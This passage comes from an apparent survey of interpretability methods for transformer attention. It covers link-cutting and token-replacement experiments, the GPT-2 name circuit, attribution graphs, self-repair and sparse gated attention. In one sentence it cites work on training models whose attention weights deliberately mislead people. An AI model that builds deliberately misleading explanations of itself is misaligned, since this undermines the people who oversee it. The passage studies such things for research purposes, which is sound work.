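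In an appendix, Kervadec and colleagues test whether the links in the trace are necessary by zeroing them and keeping all the others. They never cut residual links, since that would ruin the output. Cutting traces smaller than 0.01 per cent of the graph had little effect. Above that size, the error rose quickly to a high level, and they conclude that the links are necessary. The experiment supports this for the links as a group, but it doesn't show that any particular link is needed. The appendix also doesn't compare these results with cutting the same number of other attention and feed-forward links.

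Setting links to zero can also put a model into states it never reaches in normal use, so some of the damage may come from the method rather than from losing the links. As a partial check on the main experiment, Kervadec and colleagues removed attention links before the softmax, so that the remaining weights still summed to 1, and got similar results.

A link's presence in a trace that matters is weak evidence that the link itself matters. In *Harmonic Circuit*, Yu and Xia (2026) tested both whole traces and some of their links. They used information flow routes and a best-first search to trace how two music models predict the last chord of a folk tune. The traced links made up 1.7 and 5.3 per cent of the links between different tokens in the two models. Cutting them spoiled more than 80 per cent of the predictions that had been correct, whereas cutting equally many random links did little.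 But 58 per cent of the traced links in one model and 68 per cent in the other connected tokens outside the chord symbols, and cutting a sample of those was about as harmless as cutting random links.

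## What a fixed set of links leaves out

Every method so far treats the attention weights from one run as fixed and measures what passes along the links. But the weights also depend on the tokens, so a token can affect a prediction by changing how much weight a reading position gives to other tokens, even if its own value vectors add almost nothing to the output.

### How a repeated name redirects attention

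In the name task, the answer to "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Suppose a head in a late layer updates the final "to", with scores of 2 for "Mary", 2 for the first "John" and very low scores for everything else. Each name gets a weight of 0.5. Now suppose that the second "John" changed the state of "to" in an earlier layer, in a way that lowers the first John's score to −1. The weights become 0.95 for "Mary" and 0.05 for the first "John", and the model predicts "Mary". The prediction depends on the second "John", even though this head gives it almost no weight.

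An attention graph would show a strong link from "Mary" to "to" and an earlier link from the second "John" to "to", but it would not show that the earlier link set the weight of the later one. If the weights were held fixed, deleting everything the second "John" supplied would leave the attention weight on "Mary" at 0.95.

GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, does something similar. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how it handles sentences of this kind. The model preferred the right name in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 examples. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before and record this in the state of the second "John". Four *S-Inhibition heads* in layers 7 and 8 then pass a signal from the second "John" to the final token. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the signal mostly concerns position and lowers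 attention to whichever of the first two names matches the repeated one. In later layers, *Name Mover heads* use the signal in their queries, attend mainly to "Mary" (average weight 0.59) and copy that name to the output.

Wang and colleagues replaced only what each earlier head supplied to the Name Movers' queries, using values from a sentence with three unrelated names. Doing this for the four S-Inhibition heads reduced the model's preference for "Mary", which is direct evidence that these heads influence the output through the attention weights.

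### Three ways for one head to affect another

An earlier head can affect a later one through any of the later head's three inputs:

| Type | Where the earlier head's output sits | What it changes in the later head |
|---|---|---|
| Value composition | In the source's state | What the source passes on |
| Key composition | In the source's state | The source's score |
| Query composition | In the reader's state | The scores of all the reader's sources |

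In the name circuit, earlier heads affect later ones through values, queries and keys. The repetition signal reaches the S-Inhibition heads through their values and the Name Movers through their queries. Keys matter in a side route, where one head copies information about the first "John" to the next word, "went". Another head, at the second "John", then attends to "went" because the key at "went" now encodes that "John" came before it.

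A plain attention graph describes only value composition correctly. For key composition, it contains the path from "John" to "went" to the second "John", but the path looks the same whether "went" passed on information about "John" or only received more attention because of it. Query composition appears as a link into the reader followed by a residual link, with no connection to the attention weights it changed. The graph is most misleading when an earlier token reduces the attention a source receives. The link from that source then becomes weak or drops below the threshold, and the path that would have shown the earlier token's role disappears with it.

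For a small change to the input, the change in a head's output is approximately

Σ aⱼ × (change in vⱼ) + Σ (change in aⱼ) × vⱼ

where aⱼ is the weight on source j and vⱼ is its value vector. Methods that fix the weights cover only the first sum. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) includes the second by differentiating the softmax. If uⱼ measures how much source j's value vector favours the answer, then raising that source's score by a small amount changes the head's support for the answer at a rate of

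aⱼ × (uⱼ − ū)

where ū is the weighted average of u over all sources. Attending more to a source helps only if it favours the answer more than the current mixture does.

However, derivatives can badly underestimate large shifts in attention. In the example, let u be 1 for "Mary" and −1 for "John". Removing the effect of the second "John" on the scores lowers the head's support for "Mary" from 0.90 to 0. The derivative at the actual weights predicts a drop of only about 0.27, because nearly all the weight is already on "Mary" and small changes in the scores barely affect it.

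### Why a head attended where it did

Anthropic's *attribution graphs* had this problem. Their nodes are mostly features, which are directions in a model's internal vectors that researchers can often label with a concept, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues froze the attention weights so that each feature's effect on the next would be linear and easy to divide up. The graphs therefore showed what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. For example, when the model completed the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had almost no traced influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspected that it acted mainly through the attention weights.

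Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. If the reader's state and the source's state are each a sum of features, multiplying out the query and key behind an attention score gives one term for every pair of features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes this as

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ zⱼ (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + bias terms

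Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i in the reader, and qᵢ is that feature's vector after multiplication by the query matrix. For the source, zⱼ is the strength of feature j, and kⱼ is its key vector. The features come from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. The sum doesn't match the state exactly, so Kamath and colleagues also include a term for the error.

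They also calculate how much each head contributed to each link between features, because explaining a head's attention is useful only if that head mattered. The number of possible sequences of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them, so they place features at every layer. The drawback is that effects through feed-forward blocks are no longer linear and may be specific to one prompt.

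Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The earlier graph had a strong link from "Sally" to the output, which explains little. The new method showed that the relevant heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features in the keys of "Sally" for 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to suppress these features in fewer than half as many heads, which suggests that the other heads had been compensating.

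Questions about the colour of a banana give a clearer example of information that exists only in the weights. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases the graph contained strong links from the word "banana", and the features at the start of those links showed no clear difference that would explain the opposite answers. But different heads carried the links. One group attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they clashed. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads alone flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". A graph that averaged the heads would not have shown this difference.

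Kamath and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. The method explains attention scores, but an attention weight also depends on every competing score. A score of 5 for "Sally" produces a weight of 0.95 if its only rival scores 2, and 0.12 if the rival scores 7. The terms that lower a rival's score are available, but a person has to find them by hand. The case studies also ignore position, which should matter if a text mentions several aunts and the model has to pick the latest. In a multiple-choice example, heads attended to the option marked by a "correct answer" feature, but error terms obscured how the model had determined which option was correct.

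*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) splits each head's query-key matrix into 64 pairs of directions, which avoids the need to train a dictionary of features. In GPT-2 small, 20 or fewer pairs, and often only two or three, accounted for an attention score. The method then finds which earlier heads wrote along those directions into the reader or the source. Removing one of these signals typically changed a state's length by less than 1 per cent, yet usually weakened the model's preference for the right name. The traces covered only cases where a head gave one source more than half its weight, so they provide little information about heads that spread their attention. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) refines the method to make the signals easier to describe in words.

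### Tracing through queries, keys and values together

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, extend backward tracing to all three inputs and to the feed-forward blocks. Their method, Unpack, needs one run of the model and no trained features. It starts from the predicted word's *logit*, the number that a final softmax turns into a probability, and works as follows:

1. Credit each head, feed-forward block and embedding with the amount its output at the last token adds to the logit.
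2. Divide a head's credit among its source tokens.
3. Split each source's share into thirds. One third goes to the components that shaped the source's key, one to those that shaped its value, and one to those that shaped the reader's query.
4. Divide a feed-forward block's credit among its neurons, then among the components that activated them.
5. Repeat until all the credit reaches the embeddings.

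Step 4 treats a feed-forward block as a lookup table. Each neuron has a fixed input vector, which works like a key, and a fixed output vector, which works like a value. The block adds up the output vectors of the neurons that the current state activates. Credit stays at the same token in this step, whereas in step 3 the key and value thirds of the credit move to the source token.

On 100 prompts for the name task in GPT-2 small, the best version gave "Mary" more credit than any other token 97 per cent of the time. The matching version that followed only keys did so 21 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the missing queries and values. They didn't test a version that followed only values, so the comparison doesn't show how much queries and keys add to the values-only tracing that earlier methods already provide.

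A high score for "Mary" could also reflect simple copying. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at credit for the wrong answer, "John", and compared it with sentences containing three different names:

| Token | Credit for predicting | Per cent of positive credit |
|---|---|---|
| Third of three different names | Itself | 23.9 |
| Third of three different names | The name it replaced a repeat of | 8.7 |
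| First "John" | "John" | 22.2 |
| Second "John" | "John" | 7.3 |

The first "John" gets about as much credit as a name normally gets for predicting itself, while the second gets about as little as an unrelated name. This is consistent with the second "John" both promoting its own name and triggering the signal against it. In three of five larger models from the Pythia family, the second "John" had clearly negative credit. A graph built from attention weights could not show this because those weights are never negative.

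Chen and colleagues also argue that queries and values carry part of the suppression, because the gap between the two Johns is 7.3 points when they follow keys alone and 14.9 when they follow keys, queries and values. Almost all of the increase comes from the first "John", whose credit rises from 15.5 to 22.2. The second "John" falls only from 8.2 to 7.3, so most of its drop from normal copying was already visible with keys alone.

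The evidence about individual connections is better. Tracing backward from the Name Movers' queries, Unpack ranked an S-Inhibition head first among earlier heads in the median case. It also recovered the known connections into the S-Inhibition heads' values and through keys, with median ranks of 1 to 3. But Chen and colleagues knew which type of connection to look for and filtered for it. Without that filter, feed-forward blocks and early heads accumulated high scores because many paths passed through them, a problem that path counts also have. The equal split into thirds is also a convention, like rollout's even split between attention and the residual connection.

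### Contributions that cancel

GPT-2 small also has two heads that attend to "Mary" and *lower* its logit. Wang and colleagues call them Negative Name Movers and suggest that they may keep the model from making overconfident predictions. On an attention graph, their links look just like those of the heads that raise the logit of "Mary".

Signs matter even more when several links form a path. Suppose token P affects the output through X and Y, and token R affects it through Z. Each link multiplies what passes along it by a number, which may be negative:

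| Route | First link | Second link | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| P → X → output | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| P → Y → output | 2.5 | −2 | −5 |
| R → Z → output | 1 | 2 | 2 |

P adds 6 − 5 = 1 to the output and R adds 2. Ignoring the signs gives P 11 and R 2, so P seems to account for 85 per cent of the total. Maximum flow, with the sizes of the numbers as capacities, gives P 4 and R 1. Both methods rank P above R, but removing R's whole contribution would lower the output more than removing P's. A signed total can also mislead, because P's total is small but blocking only its route through X would lower the output by 6.

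In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) argues generally against maximum flow. Capacities can't be negative, so the method has to discard signs, and it scores how much could pass along a route rather than how much arrives. If effects are linear near the actual run, contributions along different paths add, even when the paths share links. The argument is right for measuring contributions, but Oskin only proposes ranking components by signed path sums and has not yet tried it.

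What Oskin did measure is how much cancellation there is. In a model with the GPT-2 small architecture, the contributions against the predicted word were typically 20 times as large as the net contribution in its favour. Across 18 models the median was seven times. The 53 strongest components were enough to reach 90 per cent of the net total, but reaching 90 per cent of the total without signs took 23,971. (A component here is one feed-forward neuron or one dimension of a head's value vector.)

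The figure of 53 is small partly because of how the count works. If the contributions are 5, 5, 5, 5 and −17, the net is 3, so any one of the four positive components is enough to reach 90 per cent of it. Removing components gives better evidence. In the median case where removal changed the prediction, taking out the 13 strongest components was enough. Removing the same number at random rarely changed it. The removals also lowered the logit by only about half the sum of the removed components' contributions, because the remaining components changed what they computed.

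Cancellation is a practical problem for backward tracing too. If two inputs contribute 6 and −5 to a score, dividing each by their sum assigns them 6 and −5 times the original credit, and repeating this over several layers produces very large numbers. Unpack avoids this by keeping the divisor at or above 80 per cent of the sum of the absolute values, which here is 8.8. The shares become 0.68 and −0.57, which is stable but loses 89 per cent of the credit. In a test on ten prompts with no minimum divisor, "Mary" ranked above the second "John" only half the time. With any minimum from 20 per cent upward, it ranked above both Johns every time.

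### What feed-forward blocks do to a path

The feed-forward block between two attention blocks can change anything that attention delivered. Suppose attention adds (3, 0) from a source token to a reader's state, and the feed-forward block then adds (−3, 1). The original vector is gone, although the residual link into the next layer looks as strong as before. If the block would have added the same 1 without that vector, the source's information is gone too. Otherwise, the information survives in another form.

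Feed-forward blocks can also make the effect of one source depend on another. For example, a neuron might receive a from one token and b from another, and output a + b − 1 when this is positive and 0 otherwise. If a and b are both 1, the output is 1, and removing either token reduces it to 0. Any method that divides the credit between the two tokens will therefore understate the effect of removing one.

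Feed-forward blocks matter even for copying a name. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still do this task after they disabled any single feed-forward block except the first, but not after they disabled all the later ones together. They left the blocks' exact role to future work, so the account of even this well-studied circuit covers only the attention part of the computation.

Oskin measured how much of its direction a vector keeps as it passes through the layers. A vector added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the end of the model, while one added in the last third kept up to eight tenths. Attention also contributes to these changes. Information may survive a change in direction, since a single linear map, the same for every text, accounted for about three quarters of what a typical layer added. A tracing method could in principle correct for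 such a map.

Tracing feed-forward inputs backward doesn't necessarily identify the components that produce an answer. Oskin started with the components that wrote directly to the output, added those that supplied 90 per cent of each neuron's input, and repeated this until the set stopped growing. The trace stayed at one token position, recording attention components but not following them to other tokens. Removing the eight components that contributed most to a neuron's input cut its activation to about a third, so the links were real influences. But when Oskin kept only the traced set at that position, the model made its original prediction 60 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for an equally large set chosen only by direct contribution to the output.

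## Experiments that remove links

In 2019, two papers with opposing titles disputed whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the dispute as one of the reactions to the attention pictures that transformers and BERT made popular. But the experiments used recurrent networks, an older type of model that reads a text one word at a time and carries a running state forward.

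### Shuffled weights in recurrent classifiers

In these classifiers, a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces one state per word. A single attention layer gives each state a weight and adds up the weighted states, and a small classifier turns the sum into a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, changing them should change the prediction. For each text, they kept the states fixed, shuffled the weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. Many predictions hardly changed, even where one word had held most of the weight. For a negative film review in which the word "waste" had a high weight, the median change was 0.006.

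They also searched for *adversarial* weights, which had to differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, the search found weights that came close to the largest difference their measure allows. In the film review, it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. The clearest exception was detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. Changing the weights did change the positive predictions there, probably because a few words are enough to indicate diabetes.

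Jain and Wallace also measured the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients, which helps explain these results. It averaged between 0.08 and 0.47 for the recurrent networks, depending on the task, and between 0.48 and 0.84 for a simpler network that processes each word separately. A recurrent state labelled "waste" also holds information from the rest of the review, so moving weight to another state may change little. Above the first layer of a transformer, attention weights also apply to states that mix information from several tokens.

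Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the model would never compute the substituted weights itself. Searching for weights separately for each text also leaves a lot of freedom. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces their states to a single number, so many sets of weights will give the same answer. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) makes the same objection and describes training models whose real weights mislead people.

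Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the classifiers needed attention by retraining each one with equal weights on every word. On two news tasks, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell by less than 0.01, so shuffling the attention weights could hardly have mattered there. They dropped those tasks and kept four others: one on diabetes, one on telling two kinds of anaemia apart, and two on film reviews (SST and IMDb).

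Next they trained a second model to match the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible from the original's. This *trained adversary* has to produce its attention weights from the text, like any other model. On all four tasks, its attention weights were clearly different from the original's, with no real loss of accuracy. However, for a similar change in predictions, it could not move the weights as far as the search on single texts had.

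To see whether a set of weights identified useful words, they gave the weights to a simple model that looks at each word in isolation:

| F1 score | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent model, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
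| Simple model, weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the recurrent model's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the recurrent model's weights do contain information about which words matter. The adversary's weights mostly made the simple model worse, which Wiegreffe and Pinter take as a reason not to treat the adversary's weights as an equally good explanation. But the IMDb adversary behind the last row classified reviews as well as the original model, with an F1 score of 0.905. An accurate model can therefore use weights that poorly indicate which words matter, which is close to what Jain and Wallace warned about. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that such models exist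 and that this should worry anyone who wants one true explanation from attention.

They also retrained the original model with eight random seeds. The attention weights for SST barely changed between seeds. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot even without an adversary, so the adversarial weights there looked less remarkable.

Later papers questioned how much the adversaries show. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that an adversary trained to copy the original model's mistakes will tend to pick up similar patterns, which limits how different its weights can become. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training failed to produce weights that differed from the original's on question answering and inference tasks, so how easily the weights can be swapped evidently depends on the task.

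These results leave open how changing attention weights affects a model with stacked layers. In the 2019 classifiers, the decision depends entirely on one weighted sum. In a transformer, changing the attention weights in layer 3 changes the states from which every later layer computes its queries, keys and values, so a small effect can grow. It can also disappear, because the residual connection carries the reading token's old state past the altered layer and later layers can fetch the same information again. Jain and Wallace held the states fixed, which was reasonable with one attention layer but prevents either effect from occurring.

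### How to cut a link

In a transformer, the usual way to cut a link is the causal mask's method of setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax. The softmax then shares the link's weight among the remaining sources in proportion to what they already had. In the three-token graph, C2 gave A1, B1 and C1 weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Cutting the link from B1 changes these to 0.33, 0 and 0.67. The head's output then changes by

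a × (m − v)

where a is the weight of the cut link, v is the source's transformed state, and m is the weighted average of the other sources. One can instead set the weight to zero after the softmax and leave the others alone. The output then changes by −a × v, which is exactly the loss of that source's contribution.

These two cuts can give very different results. In the earlier example, B1 had a weight of 0.7 but a transformed vector of length 0.1, so cutting its link after the softmax removes a contribution of length 0.07. Cutting it before the softmax removes the same contribution but also raises A1's from 0.5 to 1.67. A link from an attention sink can therefore look important because removing it amplifies the other contributions.

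Cutting one link at a time can also lead to the opposite error of missing links that matter. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give an example with three sources whose weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and whose values are 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. If either of the first two links is cut, its weight goes to the other, and the output is still 1. Cutting both brings it to 0. They call this *attention self-repair* and compare it to a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner. Stopping either soldier alone doesn't save the prisoner, so testing one soldier at a time would wrongly suggest that neither was responsible.

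Gradients have the same weakness, because raising one source's score helps only if that source supports the answer more than the others do. Edin and colleagues prove that when all the sources support it equally, the gradient is close to zero even though together they determine the output. They correct for this by calculating the gradients from a flatter softmax, which brings in sources with different content. The correction improved on earlier gradient methods in a benchmark for finding circuits, though they chose it because it worked in trials rather than deriving it. The simplest precaution when cutting links is to cut similar sources together as well as one by one.

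### Attention knockout

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) cut links in large groups, a method they call *attention knockout*. They tested a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J on about 1,200 factual prompts each, keeping only prompts that the model completed correctly. A typical prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple".

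For each prompt, they cut every link from the subject ("Beats Music") to the last token, in all heads, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 or five in GPT-J. They repeated this with the window at each depth. Cutting these links in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent of its original value. Cutting the links from the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last token thus appears to take in the relation ("is owned by") before it takes in facts about the subject.

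An attention graph contains links from the subject to the last token in every layer, so it could not have shown this order. The number of links cut is about the same at every depth, so the size of the cut can't explain the peaks. The experiment is direct evidence that the prediction depends on those links as a group, but it doesn't identify which of them matter, because each cut covers every head, several tokens and several layers.

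To study what information the subject carried, Geva and colleagues also converted the state at its last token into a ranking of vocabulary words. In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Early feed-forward blocks added most of this information. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), however, found that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contributed more than feed-forward blocks at the same position. A map of the important layers in GPT-2 may therefore not apply to a newer model.

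### Adding attention instead

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, strengthened links instead of cutting them. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help relay context through a sentence, so they added a constant to the attention scores of these tokens in every head and layer. With the largest constant, 2, the average weight on such tokens five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. These are increases of 16 and 24 per cent, but the weights were small to begin with, so the change involved a much smaller share of all attention.

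GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama did not improve. A larger Llama got worse by up to 5 percentage points, but it was tested with only two random seeds. OPT improved by about 1.6 points at short distances and lost about 0.3 points at longer ones. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's behavior rather than causing it, and that these tokens matter because of what their states contain.

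That may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. They checked that attention had moved only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90, a gap they acknowledge. They also report the effects in percentage points of "degradation", but the only degradation they define in percentages is the fall in average attention with distance. If that is what they measured here, the experiment did not test predictions at all. Even a clean null result would show only that extra attention didn't help. A link can already carry all the information needed by the token that attends through it, so strengthening the link might do nothing even if cutting it does harm.

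In a separate retrieval test, the models had to pick the right name from four at a distance of 80 tokens. OPT succeeded in 84 per cent of trials and the smaller Llama in 58.5 per cent. Llama's attention had fallen by 90 per cent at that distance and OPT's by 82 per cent, so the model that lost more attention also did worse. Dangal and Shakya, however, say the result is the opposite of what their attention measurements would predict.

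### Compensation by other parts of the model

Removing a link can also leave the output unchanged because later parts of the model compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might lead the network to develop backups.

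Part of the effect arises because models rescale each state to a standard size. If removing a head's output shortens the state, the rescaling enlarges what remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that rescaling alone can offset around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but the amount varied so much from token to token that any average is rough.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensation isn't a response to damage. They asked four models to judge whether statements were true, using pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 per cent of the preference for the right verdict. Instead of just deleting this signal, they set it to a series of strengths λ, where 1 is normal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal from the opposite statement. They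 then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the verdict:

contribution = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is what the component contributes regardless of the signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. The measured responses were close to straight lines, whereas a backup that switched on only after damage would give a flat line and then a rise. Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. For 52 of them γ was negative, so they were already opposing the signal in the undamaged model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads in the name task followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

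Cutting a link can have a small effect because a later component was already offsetting the link's contribution, or because a dormant backup switched on after the cut. Suppose a link adds 5 to the right answer's logit and a later component, responding to that information, subtracts 2. Cutting the link removes both effects, so the logit falls by 3. That is the correct measure of the link's influence, even though its direct contribution was 5. If instead a backup switches on after the cut and supplies 2, the logit also falls by 3, but the link was responsible for all 5 in the normal run. A single cut can't distinguish these cases, but a series of partial cuts might.

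The straight-line rule is good evidence against the idea that these components are dormant backups, but its scope is limited. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because their weights promote or suppress words for true and false, and the lines flatten beyond λ = −1. They also attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked to rescaling. This is consistent with the earlier figure of 30 per cent, which is a share of a head's direct effect, not of the change in other components.

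Their work also explains why ablations are hard to compare. Setting a neuron to zero, or to its average, may remove the signal on one prompt, leave half of it on another, and push the signal outside its normal range on a third. Masking a link is less disruptive because the head still outputs a weighted average of real value vectors. But if the head normally gives one token nearly all its weight, masking that link can still produce an unusual state, which may make both null results and large effects misleading.

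### Direct and mediated dependence

Even if nothing compensates, the information may take another route. Suppose we cut both links from A to C in the three-token graph, the one from A0 to C1 and the one from A1 to C2. C can no longer read A directly, but A0 still reaches C2 through B1. If the output stays the same, this shows at most that C doesn't need its *direct* links to A. The cuts leave its *mediated* dependence, through B, intact. To block both, we would also have to cut the link from A0 to B1. Similarly, knocking out links in layers 20 to 28 doesn't remove information that arrived before layer 20.

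Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, state the difference as a theorem about models that write out their reasoning before giving an answer. Their method, CASE, includes a mask that prevents the answer's tokens from attending to the question in any head or layer. Let z be the question, h the states of the reasoning tokens and y the answer. With the mask in place,

p(y | z, h) = p(y | h)

so once the reasoning states are fixed, the question makes no further difference. The proof follows from the structure of a layer. The mask makes every weight from question to answer zero, and the residual connections and feed-forward blocks move nothing between positions, so the question can enter only through h. This holds in the first layer and then in each layer above it.

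The theorem concerns the states of the reasoning tokens, not their words. The model computed those states while it could still attend to the question, so they may hold details of the question that are missing from the written reasoning. Likewise, the state of any token between a source and a reader may hold details of the source that are missing from the token's text, and cutting the direct links from source to reader doesn't remove them.

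In experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, replacing all the reasoning with dots changed the answers to only 4 per cent of a set of easy science questions without the mask, but 61 per cent with the mask and no retraining. Without the mask, the model could evidently answer by reading the question directly. Swapping in a different question while keeping the reasoning text changed 36 per cent of the answers without the mask and 2 per cent with it, so hidden traces of the question in the reasoning states had little effect in this test.

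CASE also compares the mask with deleting the question and letting the model answer from the reasoning text alone, which would block the indirect route through hidden states too. This comparison is harder to trust because swapping the question still changed 20 per cent of the answers after the deletion, when the model could no longer see it. Something else must have varied, perhaps the answer options or the random sampling of words.

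Another type of cut separates a head's effect on where later heads attend from its effect on what they pass on. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes *pattern-preserving ablation*, which runs the model once to record all its attention weights, then removes a head and runs the model again with the recorded weights. The removal can then change what later heads pass on, but not where they attend. If ordinary ablation has a much larger effect, the head probably mattered because it redirected attention, as the second "John" does in the name task. In the paper's experiments, the two ablations gave similar results.

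### Training a model to use few links

Many of these difficulties arise because an ordinary model can use so many other links when some are removed. Draye and colleagues' gated models, described earlier, retain less than half a per cent of their attention links and predict text almost as well as before.

During training, each link's gate opens at random with a probability that depends on the match between the reader's query and the source's key, and the layer multiplies the softmax weight by the gate. Training then solves a constrained problem:

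minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ τ

The limit τ is slightly above the original model's loss. A multiplier controls how strongly training pushes gates to close, and it rises automatically while the loss is below τ and falls when the loss is above it. An extra term keeps the new model's word probabilities close to the original's. The method needs no threshold on the weights or fixed number of links per token, and it can close every gate in a head that has nothing useful to pass on.

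The retrained models also have simpler circuits. In one task, the models had to continue a repeated string of letters. Draye and colleagues ranked heads by the effect of patching each one, then counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90 per cent of the model's preference for the right letter. The original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse one needed 9. Across their tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. They tried two ways of switching parts off and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit, so the absolute sizes are probably too low, but they did this for both models.

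The savings also apply to attribution graphs, where most of the work is finding which heads carry an effect between two features. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model accounted for 80 per cent of the effect of "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Closed gates contribute exactly zero to the attribution scores, so they can be skipped, and the time per graph fell from hours to minutes.

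Exact zeros make backward traversal far more meaningful because researchers don't have to choose a threshold for which links count as missing. If no open route leads from a token to the final state, none of that token's value vectors reached the prediction. We can now learn something about the text from the existence of a link, which was previously the weakest claim we could make about one.

A closed gate still doesn't rule out every kind of dependence. In Draye and colleagues' formula, the gate acts after the softmax, so a source with a closed gate still counts in the total by which the softmax divides. Suppose two sources each have a score of 2 and the second one's gate is closed. The first gets a weight of 0.5. If the second token changes and its score drops to −1, the first one's weight rises to 0.95, although no open link leads from the second token to the reader. Changing the second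 token might also open its gate. Entmax, the alternative to softmax described earlier, avoids the problem with the total, because small changes to the score of a token with zero weight don't affect the other weights.

A sparse graph also doesn't guarantee a short list of sources. The 0.22 per cent of links that remain in GPT-2 amount to roughly one or two open links per token in each layer, counting all twelve heads. If every token drew on itself and one other token in each layer, the backward set could in the worst case cover all 64 tokens of a training text after six layers.

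The larger limitation is that the retrained model may use different routes from the original, since training rewarded it only for making the same predictions with fewer links. Draye and colleagues note that restricting an already trained model to its strongest links breaks its performance. The sparse model works because its other weights changed to suit the remaining links, some of which may now carry information that used to travel by other routes. A route found in the sparse GPT-2 is therefore a hypothesis about the original GPT-2, which one could test by cutting the corresponding links in the original. An auditor who can choose which model to deploy could more simply deploy the sparse model and trace that.

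## Experiments that replace tokens

Cutting links tests particular routes, while replacing a token in the prompt and running the model again tests whether the prediction depends on that token by any route. Like Abnar and Zuidema's blank-out test, this covers all of the token's effects but doesn't show which route carried them. It takes one run per token, but the results can be used to check scores that need less compute. If a score measures influence, replacing the tokens it ranks highest should change the output most.

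Jin and colleagues used this standard to test rollout and flow in text generators, along with a new score that follows only the best route from each token.

### The path of least resistance

The new score uses the same graph as rollout, with averaged heads and half-and-half residual links, and treats each link as an electrical wire. A link's resistance is 1 divided by its weight. A route's resistance is the sum over its links, as for wires joined end to end, and a token's score is 1 divided by the lowest resistance of any route from its embedding to the final state. One backward sweep finds the best route for every token:

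1. Give the final state of the last token a resistance of 0.
2. For each node one layer down, consider every link from it to a node that already has a value. Add the link's resistance to that node's value and keep the smallest sum.
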